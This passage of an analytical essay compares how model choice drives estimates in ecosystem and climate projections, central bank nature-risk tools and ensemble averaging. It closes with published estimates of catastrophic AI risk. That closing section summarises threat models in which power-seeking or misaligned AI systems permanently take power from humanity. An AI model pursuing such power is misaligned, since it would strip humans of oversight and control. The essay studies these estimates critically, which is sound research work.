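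Vollert and colleagues prefer the experts' limits, though they acknowledge that experts can be biased and can contradict one another. They had no data on what happens after a real removal of dingoes, so the comparison shows how much the rule matters but not which rule predicts best. A bank worried about ecological collapse has particular reason to check the rule, because the usual one excludes any ecosystem already on its way to losing a species.

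### Model and scenario in the ocean

Neither of these studies compares differences between models with differences between scenarios, but results from Tittensor and colleagues allow a rough comparison for the ocean. They ran nine marine ecosystem models with results from two climate models, although only seven used both. On average, the models project that the total mass of ocean animals will fall between the 1990s and 2099 by about 19% under high emissions and about 7% under strong climate policy. The average therefore differs by about 12 percentage points between the two scenarios.

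Individual models differ much more. The Queensland University of Technology press release *Marine ecosystem models may greatly underestimate future climate change impacts* describes how Ryan Heneghan and colleagues compared eight marine models. Their projections for 2100 range from a 30% fall in animal mass to a 5% rise.

| What changes | Effect on the projected change in marine animal mass |
|---|---|
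| Emissions scenario | 12 points between the two averages |
| Marine ecosystem model | 35 points between the lowest and highest of eight models |
| Generation of climate models | 2 to 2.5 points between averages |

The first two rows are not fully comparable. A range between extremes is always wider than a difference between averages, the sets of models differ, and the press release doesn't name the emissions scenario for its range. Tittensor and colleagues compare the scenarios more fairly by drawing a band of one standard deviation around the average for each. With the newer climate models, the two bands separate completely only after the 2080s. The scenarios therefore differ by less than the usual disagreement among the models for most of this century, but the benefit of lower emissions is clear by its end.

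The last row of the table shows the effect of moving to a newer generation of models. The newer climate models project more warming, which deepens the projected decline, and the ensemble gained three new marine models at the same time. The global average hardly changed, but in 29% of the ocean the projected change switched from a fall to a rise or vice versa. A lender to fishing fleets in one region could therefore see its estimate reverse between releases.

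Agreement between the marine models also varies by region. In most of the ocean, more than 80% of them agree on the direction of change, but in the subtropical gyres, the large rotating currents on either side of the equator, half project a rise and half a fall. One cause is that the two climate models project opposite trends in plankton growth there.

Checking marine models against past observations could show which ones deserve more trust, but *Quantifying the ecological consequences of climate change in coastal ecosystems* notes that such models still largely lack formal validation. QUT reports that many of them use optimistic assumptions about how energy passes up the food chain, so the true decline could be greater than projected.

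### What central banks calculate

In April 2026, the NGFS wrote that fully developed scenarios for nature-related financial risk did not yet exist. Central banks have instead built tools that estimate parts of the risk. These tools usually describe damage to nature, but they do not always include an ecosystem model that calculates it.

*The ecosystem service degradation sensitivity indicator (EDSI)* (Gallet, Hendricks and Prodani, 2024) presents an indicator from De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, designed to estimate credit losses rather than only list exposed loans. The EDSI uses the severity of a shock to an ecosystem service, an industry's dependence on that service, and the state of nature where a company and its suppliers operate to determine how much value the company's assets lose.

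A Merton model then turns the lower asset value into a higher probability of default, as in the climate stress test of power companies. Gallet and colleagues' final indicator is the bank's losses as a share of the capital it holds above its required minimum. For a bank with 5 million of such capital and 1 million of losses, the indicator would be 20%.

Analysts using EDSI can vary the shock and the data that represent the state of nature. But they choose the size of the shock themselves instead of calculating it with an ecosystem model, so there is no ecosystem model to replace. A later framework from the same central bank, by Gallet, Prodani and Rang, extends the work to market risk (losses on assets such as shares and bonds).

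The European Central Bank (ECB) uses a method called nature-related value at risk (NVaR). *Nature at risk* (Ceglar, Jwaideh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the euro area. The paper identifies which industries depend on an ecosystem service, estimates how its decline would reduce each industry's output, and traces the effects to companies and banks. In a severe scenario of surface-water scarcity, up to 24% of the euro area's output could be at risk. The paper varies the shock scenario, but the method as the NGFS describes it has no step for comparing ecosystem models.

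The ECB's figure has also changed. In May 2025, ECB board member Frank Elderson put the output at risk from surface-water scarcity at almost 15%, according to Bloomberg Law's *ECB Says Water Is Top Nature-Related Risk to European Economy* (2025). The two numbers alone do not show whether the difference comes from a harsher scenario, new data or a revised method.

For the United Kingdom, the Green Finance Institute and its partners published an estimate in 2024 that also uses NVaR scores for each industry. They estimated the wider economic effects with NiGEM, the economic model behind many of the NGFS climate results, and then ran a stress test of the country's seven largest banks. They concluded that physical damage to nature could change the value of the banks' domestic lending by 4–5% over the next decade. This result is for shock scenarios, and the NGFS reports no comparison of the ecosystem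 models behind it, so the narrow range does not show how far the result might move with a different ecosystem model. The UK and ECB studies are also not independent checks on each other, because both use the NVaR approach.

Researchers at the Banque de France came closer to changing the generator by estimating the effect of damage to nature on French inflation in two ways. First, they ran crop losses from published research on water stress, pollination loss, invasive species and pests through a model of global supply chains. In that model, agricultural prices rose by 13%, which added 0.54 percentage points to inflation over one to two years. Second, they used a statistical model to isolate the effect of natural shocks on past crop prices, and obtained 0.41 points.

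The two results are encouragingly close, but the methods start from different shocks, so the gap of 0.13 points mixes a change of scenario with a change of model. The second method can also capture only the kinds of shock that have already affected prices. Neither method models how species interact, so the comparison cannot show how sensitive the inflation estimate is to the choice of ecosystem model.

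Extending past trends is another way to do without an ecosystem model. Crisóstomo (2025), in *Quantifying firm-level risks from nature deterioration*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, estimates that global shares would lose 26.8% of their value on average if nature kept declining. He projects biodiversity by fitting curves to an index of extinction risk from 2000 to 2020. For land degradation, he has data only for 2015 and 2019, and extends a straight line through them. He then adds accelerating damage and tipping points with his own formulas. He uses two methods to value companies but does not vary the ecological modelling.

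| Exercise | Headline result | What the analysts vary |
|---|---|---|
| EDSI | Share of a bank's spare capital lost | Shock, data on the state of nature |
| NVaR for the euro area | Up to 24% of output at risk | Shock scenario |
| UK estimate | 4–5% change in the value of domestic lending | Shock scenario |
| Banque de France | 0.54 or 0.41 points of inflation | Shock and economic method together |
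| Crisóstomo | 26.8% average fall in share values | Method of valuing companies |

Some other projects do connect ecosystem and economic models, but use them mainly to compare policies. For Chile, Onil Banerjee and colleagues linked models of land use and ecosystem services to a model of the economy. They found that the country's forest policies could add a total of $16 billion to GDP by 2050, and that preventing wildfires was the most effective policy. NatureFinance (2024), working with the ECB and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, explored scenarios that combine climate and nature policy. According to the NGFS, coordinated policies carried less economic risk than separate ones. These results show how an estimate changes with policy within one set of linked models.

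### A recommendation, not yet a practice

The NGFS recommends that analysts run diverse models in parallel, compare the results, test the models against observations, and publish their code. It also suggests trying different combinations of scenarios and parameters to see a wider range of outcomes. These are proposals for future work. In the exercises it describes, nobody runs one scenario through several ecosystem models and reports how the financial loss changes.

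Ecosystem models are hard to compare partly because nature has no common unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide. One model may calculate the number of species, another the mass of fish and a third the supply of water. To compare what these results imply for a loan book, analysts would first have to convert each one into a measure of the same ecosystem service, and differences in how they did so would add to the spread of estimates. The NGFS also warns that models may cover different areas and time periods, and may share no variables that could be used to connect them.

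The ISIMIP project has gathered more than 200 models of natural systems in ten fields, including water and fishing, and runs them on consistent climate scenarios. The NGFS says these models are still not sufficiently linked to the economy. For fisheries, making that link may be a fairly small step. The economic study by Johnson and colleagues already uses results from DBEM, one of the nine marine models that Tittensor and colleagues compared. Researchers could convert the other eight models' results into changes in the catch and run them through the same economic model.

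## What the spread between models does and does not measure

If researchers ran all nine marine models through one economic model, a bank that lends to fishing fleets would have nine loss estimates instead of one. The spread among them would measure how far the models disagree, but it might not contain the true loss or indicate how wrong their average is likely to be. For example, the farm bank's generators A and B agree exactly at 10% habitat loss, but both their estimates would be far too low if a new disease killed the insects.

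### Three parts of an ensemble's error

Guan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Model Ensembles in Ecosystem Modeling*, divide the error of an ensemble's average into bias, correlated error and model-specific error. Bias persists from case to case, for example when every model leaves out the same process. Correlated error varies from case to case but shifts the models in the same direction, for example when they all use the same faulty rainfall data. Model-specific error differs from one model to the next, so it partly cancels in the average.

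In the simplest version, M models all have the same bias b. Their errors vary around that bias with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ (rho), which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. (σ was the volatility of a company's assets in the Merton formula, but here it describes a model's errors.) The mean squared error of the average is

MSE = b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

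Suppose a bank averages the forecasts of three models that each tend to underestimate its loss by 3 million. Their errors vary around that bias with a standard deviation (σ) of 2 million and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5. Bias contributes 9 to the mean squared error of the average forecast, correlated error contributes 2 and model-specific error 0.7. The total is 11.7, so the typical error is √11.7, or 3.4 million. But the expected spread, the standard deviation of the three forecasts, is σ√(1 − ρ), or only 1.4 million.

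Suppose the true loss will be 10 million. The bias lowers all three forecasts to 7 million, and the correlated error might lower them by another 1.4 million, to 5.6 million. If the model-specific errors are −1.4, 0 and +1.4 million, the bank sees forecasts of 4.2, 5.6 and 7 million. Their average is 4.4 million too low, but adding 4.4 million to each forecast would not change the spread. Subtracting one forecast from another removes the error they share, so the spread contains only the model-specific errors.

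The bank can detect the bias only by comparing its forecasts with actual outcomes. If its forecasts had been 3 million too low on average over twenty years, it could add 3 million to the next one. For an event that happens only once, it could not distinguish bias from correlated error, because both shift all the forecasts in the same direction.

Adding models reduces only the model-specific part:

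| Number of models | Typical error with ρ = 0 and no bias | With ρ = 0.5 and no bias | With ρ = 0.5 and a bias of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

In the bank's case, going from three models to a hundred reduces the ensemble's typical error by only 0.1 million. A hundred models would be very accurate together if their errors were independent and they had no bias. If the correlation between errors, ρ, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected spread of the three models falls from 1.4 to 0.6 million, which makes the ensemble look more accurate, but its typical error rises from 3.4 to 3.6 million.

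The full formula of Guan and colleagues allows for a different bias in each model. Biases of 1, 3 and 5 million would shift the average as much as a common bias of 3 million, but they would also increase the spread. Biases in opposite directions would partly cancel in the average.

### How models come to share errors

Modellers usually build on existing models. *ClimateSet* (2023), which describes a collection of climate model results for machine learning, gives examples. ACCESS-CM2 uses the same atmospheric model as the HadGEM3 models, although they come from different institutes. NorESM2 is a newer version of NorESM1, and some models are versions of each other at different resolutions. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) points out that research centres can keep much of their old code, so a new generation of models may be only a partly independent check on the last one.

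Ecosystem models also descend from older models. Guan and colleagues trace many farmland models to CENTURY, a soil model, and CERES, a crop model. Some of these older models date from the 1970s and 1980s, and their core structures have hardly changed. Many ecosystem and crop models still use a type of formula from 1976 to calculate how dry soil limits plant growth.

Teams that write separate code can still use the same soil maps, calibrate their models with the same measurements or rely on the same theory. The NGFS's Phase V estimates are an extreme case of this sharing because they rely on a single damage function. Every model may also leave out a process that scientists do not yet understand.

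Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, measured how much these similarities matter. They compared the present-day temperatures in 22 climate models with observations, place by place. Averaging all 22 models left more than half of a single model's typical error, whereas about a fifth would have remained if the models' errors had been independent. They calculated that about half would remain even with infinitely many models of the same quality. Most of the improvement came from the first five models, and there was almost none after ten.

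Errors in pairs of models from the same institution had correlations of up to 0.9. Even a modest average correlation limits the benefit of averaging. If ρ is 0.3 and there is no bias, the formula implies that averaging cannot reduce the typical error below 55% of a single model's.

### Whatever models exist

Nobody picks the climate models in an ensemble at random from all the models scientists could have built, so their spread does not give a margin of error like the one a pollster can calculate from a random sample. Knutti and colleagues note that an ensemble contains the models of whichever centres had the interest and resources to take part. Most centres submit only their best model, so the ensemble is a collection of best estimates and may miss extreme outcomes.

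In the ensemble Knutti and colleagues studied, the range of warming in 2100 looked wider for two lower-emission scenarios than for a high-emission one. They had expected the opposite, because models normally disagree more as warming increases. The high-emission range looked narrower because fewer models had run that scenario. When they used only the models that had run all three scenarios, the ranges for the lower-emission scenarios shrank considerably.

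*CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (Jewson and Hawkins, 2009) concludes that the spread between the CMIP3 models most likely understates the real uncertainty, because the models are similar and share defects.

Even if we accept the sample of models as it is, the uncertainty we calculate depends on how we assume the models relate to the real climate. Suppose twenty models project warming with a standard deviation of 1°C. If each model is the truth plus an independent error, the uncertainty of their average is only about 0.2°C, and more models would reduce it further. If the real climate is instead like one more model from the same group, the uncertainty is about 1°C however many models there are. Knutti and colleagues describe methods that use each assumption. The second is more cautious, but it still fails if all the models are wrong in the same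 direction. To allow for this, *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) discusses adding an unknown discrepancy between the real climate and a representative model. The size of that discrepancy can't be estimated from the spread.

### Comparing models before combining them

Guan and colleagues want researchers to compare models before combining their forecasts in a multi-model ensemble, because averaging cannot remove a bias that the models share. In a model intercomparison project, researchers run the models under the same conditions and check them against observations to find each model's errors. Once they have measured a bias, they can correct it, improve the model or give the model less weight.

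This matters most when there are few models, as is common in ecology. Guan and colleagues simulated ensembles drawn from 50 imaginary models. When they added models in random order, the average generally became more accurate, though small ensembles varied greatly. When they added the best models first, even a small ensemble did well, and adding poor models later could make its average less accurate.

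They also warn that a model's ranking can change with the conditions, so the observations should cover the conditions of the forecast. The farm bank's records do not cover a habitat loss of 20%.

Publishing three models' results side by side, as the NGFS does, doesn't test the models against observations or combine them. Comparing EIRIN's and NiGEM's inflation results with the euro area's energy shock was closer to what Guan and colleagues recommend, though it covered only one episode.

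### Climate models that warm too fast

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, used to treat all climate models roughly equally, which some scientists call "model democracy". Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) explains why the IPCC changed its approach in its sixth assessment. In the latest generation of models, 18% projected more than 5°C of eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Studies found that the models projecting the most warming reproduced past temperatures poorly, and that those tested on the last ice age also simulated it poorly. The IPCC therefore combined the models with the temperature record and other evidence. Its projections for 2100 were 0.2°C to 0.7°C lower than the models' simple average, depending on the scenario.

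Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, show how observations can change the weights. They gave each model i a weight of

wᵢ = exp[−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²] / (1 + Σⱼ exp[−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²])

and then scaled the weights to add up to one. Dᵢ is the distance between the model's simulation of the recent past and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is its distance from another model, j. The sum covers all the other models, and the constants σ_D and σ_S set how quickly the effect of distance fades. The top of the fraction rewards accuracy. It is 0.37 for a model at a distance of σ_D from the observations, and only 0.02 at twice that distance. The bottom reduces the weight of models with close relatives. If a model has an exact twin and no other relatives, it equals 2, so the twins share the weight of one model.

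For 33 models under a high-emission scenario, weighting reduced projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1°C to 3.7°C. The likely range (66% probability) narrowed by 13%, to 3.1–4.6°C. The best model had about four times the weight it would have in a plain average, and the worst three had less than a twentieth of theirs.

Brunner and colleagues could not check these projections against the real climate at the end of the century, so they used 27 older models as substitutes. They weighted the newer models by how well they matched an older model's past, then checked the weighted projection against that model's future. The median accuracy improved by 12–22%, depending on the scenario and period, but the projection became worse in about 15% of cases. In the worst case, the weighting lowered the projected warming, but the older model then warmed more than the unweighted average. This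 test cannot detect errors that both generations of models share.

Newer observations have weakened the case against the hot models. The transient climate response is how much the world has warmed by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, if its concentration rises by 1% a year. The IPCC's range was 1.2°C to 2.4°C. In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) estimated 1.9°C to 2.6°C from data up to 2024. They found that earlier estimates from temperature trends ending in 2014 were about 0.3°C too low, partly because natural variability had temporarily slowed the warming.

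Satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere are also evidence against models at the low end of the climate sensitivity range. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found that these models do not reproduce the trends since 2001 in sunlight absorbed and heat emitted.

Scientists writing for Carbon Brief suggested matching the IPCC's projections by using only models with a transient response of 1.4°C to 2.2°C, which excluded 40% of the latest generation. More than half of Gyuleva and colleagues' range is above 2.2°C. An analyst who dropped the excluded models in 2022 would now want to restore some of them, which is a good reason to reduce a model's weight rather than remove it.

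Gyuleva and colleagues also found that no model reproduced both the surface warming since 1981 and the satellite trends since 2001, even after they filtered out much of the natural variability. They suspect that the models share a flaw, that the climate's behaviour changed between the two periods, or both. A shared flaw would not show up in the spread between the models. It could also distort the new range, because this way of narrowing estimates fails when all the models have the same bias in the quantity used.

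### When averages beat single models

Supporters of ensembles can reply that averages work well in practice. Knutti and colleagues cite their success in forecasting weather, crops, health and El Niño. Over several generations of climate models, the average has mostly matched the present climate better than any single model. Guan and colleagues also accept that averages often outperform single models.

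Part of this success is arithmetic. For any set of forecasts,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

where the variance is the mean squared distance of the forecasts from their average. In the example with forecasts of 4.2, 5.6 and 7 million and a true loss of 10 million, the average squared error is 20.7 and the variance is 1.3. The squared error of the average is therefore 19.4, which again gives an error of 4.4 million. Unless the forecasts are identical, their average always has a smaller squared error than the models have on average. But it need not beat the best model, which in this case is only 3 million too low.

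The average of the climate models often beat even the best single model, which is more than the arithmetic guarantees. Averaging helps most when models are judged on many variables, since a model that is good at temperature may be worse at rainfall. For temperature alone, Knutti and colleagues found that the average of a few good models beat the average of all 22.

An average forecast can also be more accurate than the typical individual forecast and still be of little use. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) studied 928 forecasts of returns over about three months on shares, currencies and other assets. The forecasts came from seven AI advisers, which all used Google's Gemini models but took different investment approaches. Their average forecast was off by 15.15 percentage points, compared with 15.68 for the typical adviser. But assuming that prices would not change gave an error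 of 14.99 points, so the advisers showed no clear skill.

In this case, the error was larger where the spread was larger. The average forecast was off by 10.3 points for the quarter of forecasts with the least disagreement and by 21.1 points for the quarter with the most. But the error from assuming no change rose slightly more, from 9.9 to 21.2 points. The advisers disagreed most about volatile assets, which are hard to forecast, and past volatility predicted the size of the error better than their disagreement did. Ramdowar could establish this only because he knew what had happened to the prices.

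Averaging therefore helps most when model-specific errors are a large part of the total error and any biases are small or point in different directions. The models should also be of similar quality, unless there is enough evidence to weight them, and that evidence must be relevant to the forecast. Knutti and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well climate models simulated present temperatures and how much future warming they projected, so weighting the models by their accuracy on present temperatures would hardly have changed the projection. Without any relevant outcomes, we cannot use observations to favour one model over another.

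The average must also make sense as an answer. Knutti and colleagues warn that when climate models all project large changes in rainfall but in different places, averaging them makes the changes look smaller than they are likely to be. At 20% habitat loss, generators A and B predict losses of 5 and 15 million, and neither predicts the average of 10 million.

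## How estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ, and why

Published estimates of catastrophic risk from AI range from well under 1% to more than 20%. When the farm bank compared generators A and B, it kept the loan book and the habitat loss the same. AI risk researchers have seldom compared methods while keeping everything else the same. A new method usually comes with a different definition of catastrophe, a different time frame and different people supplying the numbers. Two estimates can therefore differ even if the people who supplied them agree about how AI could cause a disaster.

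### Multiplying premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. He divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

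| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
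| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

The chain lets a critic identify exactly which premise they dispute. Carlsmith gives the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expects smaller accidents to warn people first. Someone who expects companies to ignore the warnings can lower that figure and recalculate the overall risk.

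He treats the numbers as rough. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was considering. He also warns that the number of premises may affect the answer. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so using more premises tends to produce a lower number. If someone assigns 90% to each of ten premises that are in fact certain, the product is about 35%.

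As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. But he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between the two versions, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether the number of premises affects the estimate.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new probabilities for the premises, so readers cannot tell which part of the argument had changed. Raising the first premise to 100% would increase the product only to 7.9%, while raising the third alone from 40% to 78% would bring it to 10%.

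The chain also covers only catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, leaving out AI that gives dangerous power to the wrong people and AI that fails disastrously without seeking power. Even for power-seeking AI, Carlsmith calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound, because somebody might, for instance, build such systems out of curiosity when the incentives were weak. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

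Suppose a second route, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to make its rule permanent, also has a probability of 5%. If the two routes are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Adding the second route nearly doubles the estimate without changing any of Carlsmith's six probabilities.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that routes need not be independent, and that they can overlap and differ in likelihood. In the example, the total would stay at 5% if the two routes always succeeded or failed together, and would be 10% if they could never both succeed. The paper also gives a way to divide existential outcomes into those that involve a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that do not, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. Because these two groups cannot overlap, an analyst can add their probabilities.

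Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Carlsmith worked for, asked researchers to review his report and make their own estimates of the probability of each premise. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* puts their answers into an interactive version of his argument. The median risk estimate is 9.15%. In a distribution fitted to the answers, about a tenth of experts are above 17% and a twentieth are above 27%. One of the article's examples uses more optimistic inputs and gives 0.37%.

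These differences come from the parameters, since everyone used essentially the same structure. But the exercise understates disagreement about the structure, because some reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's premises as the right way to divide the problem, and the model gives no estimate that reflects their objection.

### Panels of forecasters

Forecasters can also give a probability without writing down a chain. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar subjects. The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others.

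According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The groups were furthest apart on AI. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction caused by AI at about 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Few participants, even the most active, changed their minds.

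The 0.38% is the median of participants' estimates and was not calculated from a common set of assumptions. Participants with estimates just above and below it may have had quite different ideas of what AI will do. They wrote down their reasons, but no stated rule turns those reasons into a probability, so an analyst cannot replace one assumption and see how the median changes, as the bank could with its pollination model.

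Part of the disagreement may come from a general difference in outlook rather than from views about AI. Participants who gave higher probabilities of catastrophe from AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics. However, someone who expects AI to help people make weapons would also have a reason to give higher estimates for all three.

Who took part probably affected the estimates too. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been more worried than experts in general.

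In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute compared the two groups' forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall.

Wording can affect risk estimates more than expertise does, at least among the public. In a related survey, asking people for odds instead of percentages lowered their estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude, equivalent to a drop from 5% to 1 in 20 million. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible because they had more settled views or more practice with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still turn 5% into 0.005%, a much larger change than the gap between the two groups.

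### Rating 24 risks separately

In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries, in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

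Catastrophic harm meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage of a similar order to something like democracy or privacy. The financial threshold is fairly low for a catastrophe. Carlsmith quotes a cost of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, so a single disaster of that size would count.

The experts answered questions about two policy scenarios over the five years to 2030. In the first, business as usual, organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. In the second, they take pragmatic, cost-effective steps.

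| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigation, it stayed above 10% for five and above 5% for all 24. This part of the study resembles a climate exercise because the same people applied the same definitions to two policies. But the policies were vaguer, because Saeri and colleagues described mitigation only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different measures.

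The 21.5% average has a confidence interval of 17% to 26%. That interval reflects how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, so it is much narrower than the spread of the experts' own estimates. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes are. They also caution that their respondents were specialists with no known record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than their colleagues.

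The 24 results can't be combined into one probability without knowing how the outcomes are correlated. If 18 catastrophes each had a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent, but 10% if they always happened together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high, because the outcomes are probably correlated.

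The University of Queensland's press release *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) summarises the experts' estimates as "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI". This is valid as a lower bound, because the chance of any catastrophe cannot be less than the chance of the most likely one. But the figure covers very different harms. A reader could easily take it for a 10% chance of a million deaths, when a large enough financial loss would also count as catastrophic.

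Like the tournament, the Delphi study has no explicit model for generating estimates. The experts explained their ratings, for example by saying that those who build AI are best placed to gain from it, but the method doesn't specify how such an explanation leads to an estimate of 18% rather than 8%.

### Building up a loss from misuse

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has developed a method much closer to the models used in finance. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success.

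Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year. Each attempt must pass three stages, each with a 50% chance of success, and a successful attack costs 2 million. The expected loss is 200 × 12.5% × 2 million, or 50 million a year. If AI raises the chance of success at each stage to 60%, the loss rises to 86 million. If AI also attracts new groups or increases the damage per attack, the model can include those effects separately.

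The method has six steps. Analysts first choose representative scenarios, because they cannot model every combination of attacker, target and type of attack. They split each scenario into quantities that experts could estimate, and then estimate the risk without AI, using past incidents where possible. Next they choose indicators of what an AI system can do, usually its scores on standard tests. Experts judge how each quantity would change if attackers had a system with a given score. Finally, a computer combines the answers.

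For each quantity, the experts give a best guess and a range. The computer draws a value at random from every range, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. An analyst can use the resulting distribution of losses to estimate, for example, the probability that annual damage exceeds $1 billion.

Murray and colleagues note that narrow questions are easier to answer and show which stage of an attack contributes most to the risk. But a detailed model can leave out ways of succeeding that an expert would have included in an overall judgement. Experts may also picture different methods for the same stage, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could really happen. A coarser formula, which Murray and colleagues attribute to Wisakanto and colleagues, has only three parts: the probability that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows.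 Running the same misuse scenario through both models would directly test generator sensitivity.

To test part of their method, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer. There is still too little data on harm caused by AI to check the final estimates properly. The team intends the method to cover loss of control as well as misuse, but does not claim that it works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market.

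### Asking language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, using the exact wording from the survey of AI researchers. The models' average answer was 10.2% and their median was 10%, while the researchers' average was 16.2% and their median was 5%. The models' answers also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points compared with 23 for the researchers.

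Estimates differ even less among newer models. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 points for later ones. The average estimate barely changed with release date but rose with price, from about 7% for a typical cheap model to about 13% for an expensive one.

The language models did not reach their similar answers independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what informed people believe than the same agreement among 241 independent people would be. The models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys on this question, and 18% of their explanations mention surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources. Developers also use similar methods to shape how their models answer. As with related climate models, adding more models does little to reduce an error they share.

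Kauk also considers whether the narrowing occurs because newer models have more information about their own abilities. His results fit that explanation but do not establish it, since newer models may instead share more training data. He suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers exclude published estimates from the training data.

Language models can explain their estimates when asked, and 88% of answers named loss of control as the most likely cause of catastrophe. But the explanation may not be how the model arrived at the number. Letting models reason for longer hardly changed their estimates, though it raised the upper end of their ranges. An estimate of 10% that only names loss of control as the cause does not include a chain of probabilities, like Carlsmith's, that someone else could recalculate.

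### Six reasons for the differences

| Estimate | Outcome | Horizon | Assumed policy | Respondents | Parameters | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: 5%, later over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | His own expectation | One researcher | Six probabilities | Chain of premises |
| Carlsmith's reviewers: median 9.15% | Same | 2070 | Each reviewer's expectation | Invited researchers | Six probabilities each | Same chain |
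| Tournament: 0.38% and about 3% | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Each forecaster's expectation | Superforecasters; AI experts | Not explicit | Not explicit |
| Saeri and colleagues: up to 21.5% for one risk | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar harm | 2030 | Business as usual, or mitigation | 272 AI risk experts | Not explicit | Not explicit |
| Murray and colleagues: distribution of losses | Damage from one type of misuse | One year | None stated | Experts on AI and the type of misuse | Attempts, success rates, damage | Frequency × probability × harm |
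| Kauk: medians of 5% and 10% | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | None | None stated | 1,321 AI researchers; 241 language models | Not explicit | Not explicit |

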